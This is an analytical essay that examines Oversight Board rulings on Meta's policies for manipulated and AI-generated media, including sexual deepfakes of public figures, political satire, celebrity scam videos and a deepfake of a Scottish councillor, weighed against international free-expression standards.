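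These concerns are sensible, but they resemble reasons Meta gave that the Board found unpersuasive. Meta defended covering only speech partly because such a rule was easier to enforce. The worry about unlabeled content also applies to audio and video, since Meta would not find every fake in those formats either.

The exception also fit badly with what Meta could do at the time, because the Board had left out images, the only AI-generated format that Meta was about to label automatically. As Mathes reports, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced the day after the ruling that the company would begin labeling AI-generated images from other companies' tools when it found industry-standard markers in them. He said Meta could not yet detect AI-generated video or audio this way.

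The Board had a reason for its exception, since its proposed policy also covered edits made without AI, and people retouch photographs constantly. It explained its reasoning openly and presented the exception as temporary. But it did accept that a platform may sometimes draw a line for practical reasons that have little to do with harm. That makes Meta's 2020 rule look less incoherent and more like a compromise the company had failed to update. Meta did not adopt the Board's exception, and its current rule covers images along with video and audio.

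### Does AI need a rule of its own?

A policy that ignores how a fake was made might still be too simple if AI makes fakes much more common or convincing. Campaign Legal Center (2023), a nonpartisan group that works on election law, wanted Meta to cover altered conduct like that in the Biden video and also add special rules for AI. It proposed banning the use of AI to deceive voters in election messages and requiring a disclaimer on other AI content. It argued that AI makes manipulation a more serious problem by making it more realistic.

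The evidence on realism is mixed. In the Austrian experiment with Ursula von der Leyen, both the crude splice and the deepfake misled viewers, but only the deepfake hurt her reputation for integrity. This partly supports treating deepfakes as more harmful, though it comes from one experiment about one politician.

The argument from scale has become stronger since 2024. The Board cites a BBC report that three deceptive AI videos of the 2025 war between Israel and Iran drew more than 100 million views. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checking organizations, cited a survey in which AI-generated disinformation accounted for 20 percent of fact-checks in December 2025. That is a large share, but a rule limited to AI would still miss most of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examined.

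In 2026, in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board itself recommended a new Community Standard for AI-generated content, separate from the one on misinformation. It argued that Meta's existing methods could not cope with the volume and speed of AI content. It also thought that putting all the rules on AI labels under "misinformation" would confuse people, because much AI content is not meant to deceive.

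The proposed standard is compatible with the 2024 ruling, although it looks like a reversal. It would explain how Meta records where content came from, when it applies AI labels and when users must disclose that they used AI. Those rules have to mention AI because their purpose is to tell people about it. The Board's case for ignoring how content was made still holds for a rule against deceiving the public. Meta declined to create the new standard, and the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* calls that decision "a missed opportunity for structural clarity".

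The practical objection from 2024 also still applies. In the 2026 ruling, the Board urged Meta to invest in better detection and to put invisible watermarks on the output of its own AI tools. But it acknowledged that some AI tools don't attach the data Meta needs to identify their output, and that users can easily remove this data when it is attached. Someone who wanted to deceive people could still hide how they made a video and so evade a rule that applied only to AI.

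## Explicit AI images of public figures: the case for removal where a label cannot help

The two users whose posts led to the Oversight Board's ruling on explicit AI images did not hide that their pictures were fake. One ran an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women, and added hashtags labeling the picture as AI-made. The other posted to a Facebook group for AI creations. The Board nevertheless ruled on July 25, 2024, that both pictures had to stay off Meta's platforms, and its published decision mentions no dissent.

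The Board withheld the two women's names to avoid exposing them to further harassment, Williams (2024) reported in *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. Co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt said Meta moderates some markets and languages better than others, so the Board paired an American case with an Indian one to see whether the company protects all women fairly.

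### One picture stayed up and the other came down

The Instagram picture showed a nude woman from behind with her face visible. The same post included a similar picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the source of the fake. A user reported the post as pornography and later told the Board they worried about teenagers seeing such images. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the company's system closed it and left the picture up. The system also closed the user's appeal.

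After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again and removed it under the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" in its Bullying and Harassment rules. Meta later disabled the account.

The Facebook picture showed a nude woman with someone groping her breast, and the caption named the American public figure she resembled. Meta's specialists had already found that an identical picture, posted by another user, broke the same rule, and they had added its digital fingerprint to a Media Matching Service bank. The system therefore removed the new post automatically. Meta also closed the user's appeal automatically, and the user asked the Board to restore the post.

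Meta told the Board that it does not bank every image that breaks this rule. Its internal teams must generally approve each request, because a bank can remove too much. They had banked the American image because news reports indicated that it was spreading, and they had no such reports about the Indian one. Meta banked the Indian image only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

A tool that repeats any mistake on every copy should be used carefully, but news coverage is a poor way to choose images for it because coverage depends so much on how famous the woman is. The Board was worried about victims with no public profile, who must either put up with the copies or find and report each one themselves.

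Even sites that claim to show only celebrities have many such victims. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) examines what was then the largest open site for sexual deepfakes. The researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in its videos and found that 271 of them fell far below the site's own minimum for social media followers. They found no online presence for 29 people. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had few or no followers. Meta could hardly expect the press to alert it to each of these victims.

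The Digital Rights Foundation pointed out in a public comment that banks also work only on known images, while anyone with an AI tool can easily make a new one. In the American case, Meta gave no strikes to people whose copies were removed by the bank. The RATI Foundation for Social Change, an Indian organization that helps victims of sexual violence, told the Board that offenders often post jointly from two accounts and that Meta penalizes only one. The Board asked Meta to reconsider strikes, though it accepted that some people share these images without knowing that they are fake or that the woman did not agree to them.

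### Reports that nobody reads

Unless a report concerns child sexual abuse material, Meta's system can close it if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and Meta's technology does not detect a high likelihood of a violation. The system also closed the first report about the altered Biden video, but Biden could easily respond to the accusation in it. A delay can do much more harm to the target of a sexual deepfake. The American Sunlight Project warned the Board that such an image of a female candidate could draw hundreds of thousands of views and damage her chances, and that in some countries, including India, it could endanger her life.

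The Board considered whether Meta should exempt sexual images of this kind from automatic closing, but made no recommendation, saying it did not know enough about how Meta uses the practice across all its policies. This seems too cautious. Meta already exempts child sexual abuse material, and the Board could have asked for one more exemption without settling what should happen to reports of spam or insults. The exemption would need careful design, since users who wanted a human to read some other complaint might start reporting it as sexual abuse. It still seems justified, because the Board itself wrote that "even waiting 48 hours for a review can be harmful".

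### A rule that victims' helpers had never heard of

Under the legality part of the three-part test, people must be able to find a rule and understand it. When the Board asked what "derogatory sexualized photoshop" meant, Meta said it covers manipulated images sexualized in ways the person shown probably would not want and would therefore see as derogatory, such as a real person's head on a nude body. Moderators had this definition in their internal guidance, but the public rule used the phrase without defining it.

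The Board thought "derogatory" and "Photoshop" were both poor word choices. "Derogatory" does not make clear that the problem is a lack of consent. "Photoshop" suggests manual editing, but people now make much of this material with AI models that alter a photograph automatically or generate a new one.

The Board also objected to putting the rule under Bullying and Harassment, because many people who post these images are not trying to harass anyone. Research it commissioned found that some want to build an audience, earn money or send viewers to pornography sites. On MrDeepFakes, people who paid for videos sometimes saw themselves as contributing art to a community. Neither users with these motives nor people who want to report an image have much reason to look for the rule under bullying.

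The RATI Foundation supplied the best evidence that the rule was hard to find. Part of its work is getting AI-generated sexual images removed from Meta's platforms, yet it had never heard of the ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". It had instead been reporting the images under Meta's rules on nudity, child exploitation and adult sexual exploitation.

The Board still found that the phrase should have been clear enough to the two people who posted these pictures. That is mostly convincing, because putting a famous woman's face on a nude body is sexualized photoshop in the everyday sense of the word. Only "derogatory" is open to argument. The Facebook user said they had not meant to bully, harass or degrade anyone and only wanted to entertain people. That is a real defense if "derogatory" refers to the poster's intention, but not under Meta's internal definition, which depends on whether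 the woman would want the image.

The ambiguity mattered little for the Facebook picture, which also broke the ban in Meta's nudity policy on showing someone squeezing a woman's breasts. But the Instagram picture broke only the disputed rule. The nudity policy prohibited close-ups of nude buttocks, and Meta did not consider this picture a close-up. The legality of removing the Instagram picture, which Meta had wrongly left up, is therefore less secure.

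The Board made three recommendations about the rule's wording and place:

1. Move the ban from Bullying and Harassment to the Adult Sexual Exploitation standard, which already covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning nude or sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent.
2. Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".
3. Replace "photoshop" with a broader term for manipulated media.

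A fourth recommendation dealt with which signs Meta should treat as showing a lack of consent. In its reply, Meta (2024) agreed to replace "photoshop" but did not expect to make the first two changes. It argued that some political and social commentary is sexualized without being exploitative, and that the heavier penalties for sexual exploitation could be disproportionate for some posts under this ban.

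### Which rights the ban protects

The Board did not need to claim that the explicit images had misled anyone, so it avoided the difficulty over legitimate aim that it had met in the Biden case. It found that Meta's ban protects three rights of the people depicted:

- Physical and mental health, under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.
- Freedom from discrimination, under Article 2 of that Covenant and Article 2 of the ICCPR.
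- Privacy, under Article 17 of the ICCPR.

Privacy does not clearly explain what is wrong with these images. Unlike a leaked nude photograph, which reveals something true that a woman had kept to herself, an AI-generated nude reveals nothing about her body, and people who know it is fake learn nothing about her. Sobel's *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* argues that laws against deepfakes go well beyond privacy and defamation law because they address a separate wrong, "the outrageous use of images per se".

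The Board avoids this problem by reading privacy broadly, to include people's ability to authorize how images of themselves are created and released. That reading certainly covers a fake nude, but it might also cover an unflattering caricature or the looped clip of President Biden, neither of which the subject authorized. Control over one's image can't justify removal by itself, because it would also justify removing most political satire. The case for removal must rest mainly on the sexual content and the harm it does.

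As evidence of harm, the Board relied on a 2019 British report that summarizes studies of victims of image-based sexual abuse, a term that covers both real and fake pictures. Victims described shame, helplessness, paranoia and isolation, among other effects. The Board added that, according to researchers, sexual deepfakes may do as much harm as real images shared without consent. That comparison is uncertain because the studies were not only about fakes. But the ban depends only on fakes doing serious harm, even if real images do more.

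### Why telling viewers the truth is not enough

Under the necessity test, the Board had preferred labels to removal for clips like the Biden video. It held that a label would not be enough for these explicit images, because the harm comes from "the sharing and viewing of the image itself", not only from people believing it is real.

An AI label would have given viewers no new information in either case, because the hashtags on the Instagram post and the name of the Facebook group already identified the images as AI-generated. Strangers could still look at a sexual picture of a woman who had not agreed to it. Visitors to MrDeepFakes can likewise tell from the site's name that its videos are fake, yet the videos had drawn more than 1.5 billion views by November 2023. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* also cites earlier research suggesting that viewers often know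 such material is fake and "do not care", and that the harm to the person shown does not depend on how realistic it is.

Some harms depend on viewers believing that a fake image is real. The Board mentions an 18-year-old in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. A candidate could lose votes if voters mistake a fake picture for a real one. A prominent label might prevent some of these harms, although it can't be relied on where a family treats the mere circulation of a picture as a disgrace. But even a perfectly effective label would leave the sexual image of the public figure on display.

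Labels were the only milder measure the Board discussed, though it wrote that no such measure would be sufficient. The others do seem inadequate. An age limit would address the Instagram user's worry about teenagers but wouldn't help the woman. Some viewers might click through a warning screen because they expect something explicit behind it. Showing the post lower in people's feeds would probably help most, since fewer people would come across it by accident, but people who had joined a group or followed an account to see such pictures could still find them.

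Facebook argued in 2020 that a label gives people context, while a deleted fake survives elsewhere. That argument is also weak here. Context helps someone who has been misled about a politician, but the women pictured needed fewer people to see the images, and Meta could achieve that on its own platforms whatever other sites did.

Article 19 protects even trivial and offensive expression, so the posters' interest in sharing the pictures as entertainment has some weight. Meta judged the creative value of both posts "minimal" and concluded from the captions and hashtags that "intent was sexual rather than artistic". It also argued that online abuse drives public figures to censor themselves and silences people who witness it.

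The Board was wise not to adopt Meta's distinction between sexual and artistic intent, because asking reviewers to decide whether a nude is art gives them the kind of discretion that the legality requirement is supposed to limit. The Board did not directly answer the entertainment defense, but its reasoning suggests that the woman's interest in not appearing in the picture is the same whatever the poster's motive. The Board also noted that a picture like the Instagram one would have complied with Meta's rules if the woman had agreed to it. The ban therefore stops the poster only from using an unwilling person's likeness, which is a small loss.

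The women's fame makes little difference here. The wide latitude that the majority in the Biden case gave to attacks on a politician does not extend to these pictures, because neither was a comment on anything the woman had said or done. Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board case of Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) classes the ruling as a "mixed outcome" because it restricts expression to protect the rights of others.

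The Board observed that under Meta's rules, a picture like the Instagram one would stay up if it had no obvious signs that AI had made it. A poster could therefore keep a fake image up by passing it off as real, when admitting the fakery could have led to its removal. A platform should want the opposite. The problem arises because Meta treats evidence that an image is fake as evidence that the person shown did not consent.

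### How reliable are the prevalence figures?

The Board said that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly affect women. According to a 2023 report it cited, 98 percent of deepfake videos online were sexual, 99 percent of the people targeted were women, and the number of videos had grown by 550 percent since 2019.

All three figures come from a cybersecurity company, which the Board calls Home Security Heroes. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organization in Northern Ireland, traced them in 2026 after local politicians repeated them. The company counted 95,820 deepfake videos by searching for deepfake forums and websites and examining popular pornography sites, a method similar to the one another company, Deeptrace, used in 2019. FactCheckNI concluded that evidence supported the figures, but noted that neither company's report was strictly academic research.

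The 98 percent figure can't describe every deepfake on the internet, because that would leave only about 1,900 nonsexual deepfake videos. Cho, Le and colleagues (2023) collected 2,000 of them from YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and Bilibili in the first five months of 2023 for *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*. They searched for the word "deepfake" in four languages and then checked what else the same accounts had uploaded, so they would have missed many fakes that nobody had labeled. The company's figure is better understood as the share of deepfake videos that were sexual in the places it searched, several of which existed to host such videos.

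The growth figure is also weak because it compares counts by two different companies. Deeptrace counted 14,678 videos in 2019, and the increase from there to 95,820 is about 550 percent, but some of that increase could reflect a more thorough search. Nobody seriously doubts that the number rose a great deal.

The 99 percent figure for women is better supported, as long as it refers only to sexual deepfakes. Of the 1,942 people whom the MrDeepFakes researchers looked up, 95.3 percent were women, which is slightly lower but comes from a much more transparent count. In the nonsexual videos that Cho and colleagues collected, men outnumbered women by about 3.4 to one.

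More recent evidence supports this. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines requests on Civitai, a site where users offer rewards for custom AI content. It identifies 289 requests for deepfakes of real women and 31 for deepfakes of real men. Most were not explicit, but 23 of the 24 explicit requests that named a man or a woman were for women.

In two surveys of the general public, however, men reported abuse at least as often as women. Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, found that 2.2 percent of more than 16,000 respondents said they had been victims, with men reporting this more often than women. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports equal overall rates for men and women across all forms of such abuse, of which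 digitally altered images were the least common. It suggests that a rise in sextortion of men (threats to release their intimate images) may explain why the overall rates were so close.

These findings are compatible because the surveys and the website counts measure different things. Celebrities dominate the deepfake sites, but hardly any would turn up in a survey of the public. A survey also counts one picture sent to a friend the same as a video with a million views, and it misses people who don't know that a fake of them exists. The Board's claim about women is therefore well supported for the publicly posted sexual deepfakes of famous people it was ruling on, but less certain for private individuals.

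The case for removal would still hold if explicit AI images affected men and women equally. The Board could no longer argue discrimination, but the images would harm each person's health and privacy just as much.

### The same ban and a joke about two candidates

In August 2024, a Facebook user shared an altered poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber*. The faces of Kamala Harris, then a candidate for US president, and her running mate, Tim Walz, replaced those of the two actors. As in the original, the pair were grabbing each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which it had also applied to the explicit AI images.

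Meta restored the post after the Board asked about it. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, published that October, is a summary decision, which the Board uses when Meta has already admitted a mistake and which sets no precedent. The Board called the picture "a commonplace satirical image of prominent politicians" and warned that errors like this could suppress political speech during an election. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta’s handling of a satirical image* (2024) added that many of Meta's users had also complained that the company enforced its rules too broadly.

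We cannot tell from one mistake how often Meta removes satire under this ban, but its reason for restoring the post is worrying. The only reason *Depiction of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) gives is that the picture was not derogatory sexualized photoshop. According to the Board, Meta had decided that pinching someone's nipple through clothing does not count as sexual activity. Meta restored the post because the candidates were clothed, and apparently gave no weight to its being a political joke. A cartoonist who drew the same two politicians naked could not rely on that reasoning, and the ban explicitly covers drawings.

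The Board's proposed wording would not have prevented the error. The poster was "non-consensual" as well as derogatory, since satirists rarely ask politicians for permission. Reviewers needed a better explanation of "sexualized", with examples of satire that they should leave up. In an earlier case, the Board had asked Meta to add examples to its bullying rules and to explain how bullying differs from merely offensive speech. Meta declined both requests after studying whether they were feasible.

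The mistake also partly supports Meta's argument against moving the ban. Under the Adult Sexual Exploitation standard, the person who posted the joke could have faced the heavier penalties meant for people who share intimate images without consent. That risk does not outweigh the Board's reasons for wanting a rule that victims can find, but Meta would need to protect satire before moving the ban.

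## Is misleading people enough to justify restricting a post?

The explicit AI images harmed the women they depicted even when every viewer knew they were fake. Most other manipulated media does harm only if it fools somebody. Under the three-part test, a restriction on expression needs a legitimate aim, so in the Biden case the Oversight Board had to decide whether protecting people from being fooled counts as one.

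The Oversight Board held that misleading people is not enough to justify restricting a post, relying on paragraphs 47 and 49 of General Comment 34. It also reasoned that in politics, one side often calls a claim misleading while the other calls it accurate, and that public debate consists largely of such disputes. It added that people also alter media as humor, parody or satire, which Article 19 may protect.

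Meta's 2020 policy did badly by this standard. The Board noted that Meta had no evidence for its claim that discussion often can't correct the false beliefs such media creates. Meta also didn't explain what the policy was meant to achieve beyond preventing deception, or whether the company was knowingly departing from international standards.

The Board accepted that protecting the right to vote and to take part in public affairs, set out in Article 25 of the ICCPR, is a legitimate aim. It said Meta may act against manipulated media for this purpose, provided that it specifies its objectives and chooses necessary and proportionate measures. On this view, a misleading video is not necessarily objectionable without "a direct connection to potential offline harm". The Board's other examples of such harm were invasion of privacy, incitement to violence, intensified hate speech and bullying.

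### What General Comment 34 supports

The two paragraphs the Board cited give its conclusion only weak support. Paragraph 47 is about defamation law, and in it the UN Human Rights Committee advises states to consider not punishing people who publish false statements about public figures by mistake and without malice. In paragraph 49, which is about laws against certain opinions about history, the Committee rejects general bans on mistaken opinions and wrong interpretations of past events.

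Both paragraphs protect people who are wrong, but neither addresses people who fabricate evidence and pass it off as real. Paragraph 47 may even count against people who do this, since whoever looped the footage of the president's hand did so deliberately. A doctored video is also hard to describe as an opinion, although a caption giving someone's view of the president might be one.

The text of Article 19 gives the Board better support. Its third paragraph lists the aims that can justify a restriction: respect for the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Accuracy is not on the list, so a government that wants to restrict a false statement must show which of these interests the statement threatens. This requirement makes sense because a government that could punish statements merely for being false would also get to decide what was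 false.

But the same list makes the Board's account of legitimate aims look incomplete. It includes reputation, which a realistic fake of a real person can easily damage. The Board did not mention reputation when it discussed legitimate aims, and only the minority who wanted the Biden clip removed called it defamatory. The Board also listed the UN Special Rapporteur's 2021 report on disinformation among its sources, but in this part of the ruling it cited only the Rapporteur's 2018 and 2019 reports.

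### How much does the right to vote cover?

Article 25 is easiest to apply when a fake misinforms voters about the election itself. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician Facebook left online* describes an AI-generated video from 2025 in which Catherine Connolly, a candidate for president of Ireland, seemed to announce that she was withdrawing. Anyone who believed the video had no reason to vote for her. Facebook users shared it nearly 30,000 times before Meta removed it. Connolly, who went on to win, called it an attempt to mislead voters.

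The Biden clip concerned a politician's character, so its link to voting is much looser. Meta's rule against voter interference covers the voting process but not issues or candidates. If the right to vote protected people only from false information about that process, a policy on manipulated media would add little to the existing rule. The Board evidently understood the right more broadly, since it referred to public comments on how manipulated media could reduce trust in online information and so interfere with political processes.

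But this broader aim could cover almost any political fake. The Observer's *Deepfakes are undermining faith in politics* (2026) describes how friends and colleagues bombarded George Freeman, a British Conservative MP, with messages accusing him of betrayal. A fake video had apparently shown him defecting to Reform UK. His constituents had a clear interest in knowing which party he belonged to, even though they weren't about to vote. That interest plausibly falls under taking part in public affairs, but so does an interest in knowing nearly anything about a politician.

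The Board left Meta to define the harms more precisely, but its own recommendation on labels depends on that definition. It asked Meta to label manipulated media that may mislead but breaks no other rule. Other rules already cover many of the harms on the Board's list, so the only proven fault of much of the remaining media would be that it may mislead. This is a problem only if labels restrict expression, and the Board's description of labeling as a "less restrictive" measure suggests that they do, somewhat. The Board seems to have accepted a fairly general harm to public debate as enough to justify a mild measure.

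Its later rulings fit that reading. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, about 100,000 people saw the protest footage falsified to show support for Rodrigo Duterte. The Board let Meta leave the video up but said Meta should have given it a High-Risk label. In its 2026 ruling on the fake war footage from Haifa, the Board likewise objected that Meta had left the video up without that label.

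### The case for treating deception as a harm

People who want stricter rules can point to several effects of realistic fakes that an ordinary false statement doesn't have, or has to a lesser degree.

One argument for restricting manipulated media is that it gets past people's usual defenses. The Board wrote in the Biden ruling that such media may be "especially impervious to normal human instincts of skepticism", and co-chair Michael McConnell said in the Oversight Board's press statement that they "present special challenges". The usual remedy for a false claim is to answer it, but this works less well if people keep relying on a video they know is fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of the warned participants who recognized the fake still relied on it.

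This is a good reason to think fakes are effective, but it doesn't show what harm they do. A convincing fake video of a senator eating toast, when he really had cereal, would fool everyone without hurting anyone. If a video's content could cause harm, realism makes that harm more likely or more serious.

Another argument is that fakes damage trust in genuine evidence. By September 2026 the Oversight Board was itself writing that the spread of deepfakes "erodes trust in all public information". If viewers know that anyone can fake a recording, a politician caught taking a bribe on camera can more easily claim the footage is AI-generated. Citizens then lose one of their best ways of holding officials to account, which is a much more specific harm to public affairs than somebody believing something false.

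But no single post causes that loss of trust. Removing the Biden clip, which had 30 views, would not have measurably restored people's trust in video. The argument therefore supports a general policy of telling people what is fake more than it supports deleting any particular fake. Deletion might not help with trust anyway, since the Board warned that it can lead to accusations of a cover-up.

The argument from harm to the person impersonated does apply to individual posts. In a comment published by the Oversight Board, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian civil society organization, wrote that this harm "does not arise or dissolve according to electoral calendars". Its examples from Ukraine's experience included a deepfake of Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of the country's National Security Council, falsely claiming responsibility for the 2024 attack on Crocus City Hall,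 a concert venue near Moscow. Another deepfake showed Myroslava Keryk, who runs a Ukrainian foundation in Warsaw, making offensive remarks about Poles around Poland's Independence Day.

Keryk's case is especially hard for an approach that focuses on voting, because she was not a candidate and the video could damage her standing and her foundation's work whether or not it affected an election. But restricting the video wouldn't require a new exception under Article 19, which already lists protecting reputation as a ground for restricting speech.

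This argument is about reputation and doesn't show that deception is harmful in itself, though the injury depends on deception. Comedians also invent words for the politicians they impersonate, but this rarely damages the politicians' reputations in the same way because the audience knows who is talking. A platform that wants to protect people from impersonation therefore has to consider whether viewers can tell who is really speaking.

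### Judging the footage instead of the claim

In the Biden ruling, the Board observed that judgments about misinformation usually depend on evidence for or against a claim, whereas judgments about manipulated media concern how the message was made. This observation helps the Board's critics more than the Board acknowledged, because it means that moderating manipulated media carries less risk that moderators will be misinformed or biased against particular viewpoints.

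To decide that a video of a politician talking about refugees is fake, for example, a reviewer only needs to establish that she never said those words. Reviewers who disagree about immigration should be able to reach the same answer. Much of the fear about letting anyone restrict falsehoods is that they will use the power against opinions they dislike, but this is less of a concern when the question is whether somebody fabricated the footage.

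The remark is consistent with the Board's complaint that Meta's old policy focused on how people created content, because whether someone faked a video is a separate question from whether they used AI to do it.

Still, a rule can be neutral between viewpoints and have no legitimate aim. A ban on black-and-white video, for example, would treat every opinion equally but protect nobody. The neutrality also applies only to the first step of a decision. Meta must then ask whether a fake is satire, and whether it is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Reviewers' political sympathies can affect both answers; for instance, reviewers are more likely to recognize satire when it targets a politician they dislike.

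### When the deception is part of a fraud

A legitimate aim is much easier to find when a fake is meant to take people's money. In 2025 the Board ruled on a deepfake of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo promoting gambling. The Board criticized Meta's general performance as well as its handling of that post, as the title of Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams* indicates. A Meta spokesperson called many of the Board's claims "simply inaccurate" and said the company was testing facial recognition against such scams and "enforcing aggressively".

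The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law described similar frauds in its comment to the Oversight Board. Advertisers use fabricated videos of well-known doctors to sell "miracle" cures, and of politicians to promote fake investment schemes. Viewers can lose their savings or harm their health, and the person shown appears to have endorsed the scheme. By the time anyone has dealt with a complaint, the campaign has usually finished and the advertiser has disappeared.

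A ban on these videos is justified by the need to protect people's property, health and reputations, even if deception isn't a harm in itself. It also restricts very little valuable expression, because a fake endorsement of a gambling product contributes nothing to public debate. Restricting political fakes is harder to justify because they may contain an opinion that somebody has a right to express, even dishonestly.

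### The deepfake of a Scottish councillor

The Board dealt with a fake of this kind on September 17, 2026. In November 2025, a Facebook user had posted an album that included a short, realistic video in which a Labour Party councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The video appears to be AI-generated, and the sound did not fully match the movements of her face. According to the Board, the album and video together drew more than 5,000 views, 50 comments and 10 shares.

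The rest of the album made the fake more damaging. A seemingly genuine photograph showed the councillor and several other women with signs at a protest against the far right, and the user had named the women. The caption accused the councillor, without evidence, of tax evasion.

According to the Oversight Board's case announcement, *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), protesters across the United Kingdom had claimed that housing asylum seekers in hotels made women less safe, and the councillor was among the counter-protesters who publicly rejected this as racist disinformation. Counter-protesters had reported threats and defamation with AI-generated content. The user who brought the case said the video might put her in danger. She described its effect as "quite traumatic", according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently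 and fundamentally inadequate'*.

The councillor and another user each reported the post for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not send either report to a human reviewer, and nobody reviewed their appeals. The other user then went to the Board. Only after the Board selected the case did Meta's specialists examine the post, and they found nothing wrong with it under any of these rules:

- **Bullying and harassment.** The ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private adults, but the councillor is a public figure.
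- **Hateful conduct.** Meta read the line about rape as a claim about some refugees, and its rule applies to generalizations about all or most of them.
- **Removal as misinformation.** None of Meta's Trusted Partners, independent organizations that alert it to emerging risks, had flagged the video as false and likely to contribute to imminent harm. It did not interfere with an election either.
- **An AI label.** The user posted the video outside an election or crisis, few people engaged with it, and Meta considered it satirical. Meta therefore thought it unlikely to create a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter.

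Meta added on its own case page that the video "seems intended for comedic effect". The line is crude enough to be a joke, but the user gave no sign that it was invented, and posted it with a real photograph and an accusation that doesn't look like a joke. In its comment to the Oversight Board, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law argued that satire should be exempt from labeling only if something in the post signals that it is invented or exaggerated.

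### Was the video hate speech?

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video for breaking the Hateful Conduct rules, not for misleading people. A majority found that it broke them by accusing refugees as a whole group of serious crime and predatory sexual behavior.

The Board had already applied the same rule, which forbids allegations of "serious immorality and criminality" based on immigration status. In its *Multiple Case Decision*, a majority found against a German post because they read it as generalizing that most immigrants are "gang rape specialists". Whether the councillor video makes a similar generalization depends on how one reads the word "they".

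Meta's reading has some grammatical support. "White people do that too" obviously doesn't mean that all or most white people are rapists, and if that half of the sentence is about some white people, the first half could easily be about some refugees. But the majority's reading better explains why somebody would invent the line. The video ridicules the councillor for welcoming a group that supposedly rapes women, and this only works if viewers associate rape with refugees in general. People can smear a group without saying how many of its members they mean. Even so, the rule depends on generalization, and Meta's interpretation was not absurd.

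A minority of the Board thought the video attacked the councillor's alleged views rather than all or most refugees. They also thought the threshold for removal should be higher because the video was political speech.

The first of these arguments would be more convincing if the councillor had said the words. A user who shared a genuine clip could be criticizing her or reporting what she said. But whoever made this video wrote the line about refugees and attached her face to it, so they can't present it as an opinion she held. A post can also attack a politician and a minority at the same time. The deception therefore supports the finding of hate speech, though the Board does not make this connection in its summary of the ruling.

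The minority's point about political speech is stronger, since immigration was one of the main subjects of political debate in Britain. But Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, who had spent eight months investigating AI-generated misinformation aimed at British users, gave the Oversight Board some reason to doubt how much political conviction is behind posts like this. She believes people in countries such as India, Pakistan and Vietnam produce a significant share of Facebook's content on UK politics, and do it for money. One creator in Pakistan told her team that a single page earned him $1,500 a month, a figure they could not verify.

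McIntyre also described a deepfake in which Prime Minister Keir Starmer appeared to praise violent Muslim immigrants and "rape gangs". It had 400,000 views before she reported it to Meta. The Board's summary doesn't indicate whether the user in the councillor case had a financial motive, and expression doesn't lose its protection because someone profits from it, as newspapers do. But McIntyre's evidence suggests that Meta could reduce this material by refusing to pay for it, without first deciding whether each post is hateful.

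In its summary, the Board relies on Meta's rule and does not mention Article 20 of the ICCPR. That article requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Meta's rule is easier to break because it forbids certain allegations about a group whether or not they incite anyone.

### Deception without the hate speech

The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. Here the Board came closest to answering whether deception is enough to justify restricting a post, and its members split into three groups.

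The majority would have left the video up with a High Risk AI label, Meta's more prominent label for altered media that may seriously deceive the public on an important matter. This is consistent with the Biden ruling. The video falsely represented an elected official's views on a major public issue, which the majority thought justified a strong label but not removal. They supported the label even though the councillor was not up for re-election in 2026, because they thought the public's interest in accurate information about its politicians extends beyond election campaigns. *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network*, submitted in a case about a fake of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, takes the same position and calls the risk to public discourse "continuous".

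One minority considered the High Risk label too restrictive and preferred the ordinary AI Info label. Given the Board's own remark about bias, the milder label has an advantage, because Meta can use it to tell viewers how a video was made without judging how seriously the video might deceive them. That would be sensible for doubtful satire. It is less suitable here, because the councillor needed people to know that she had never said those words, and people also use AI for harmless edits to genuine footage.

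A separate minority would have removed the video as misinformation, arguing that the harms were grave and that Meta in practice applies few AI labels. The second reason is a serious point about whether removal was necessary, because labels can't protect people if Meta doesn't attach them.

However, Meta has to find a fake before it can act. In this case, it ignored two reports and two appeals, so a rule requiring removal would have left the video up just as the existing rules did. Once a reviewer looks at a post, labeling it is no harder than deleting it. Meta's poor record on labels is a reason to demand better enforcement, but it doesn't show that removal was the only effective measure for this video. The minority's argument about the gravity of the harm is stronger, especially if the video put the councillor at risk of violence.

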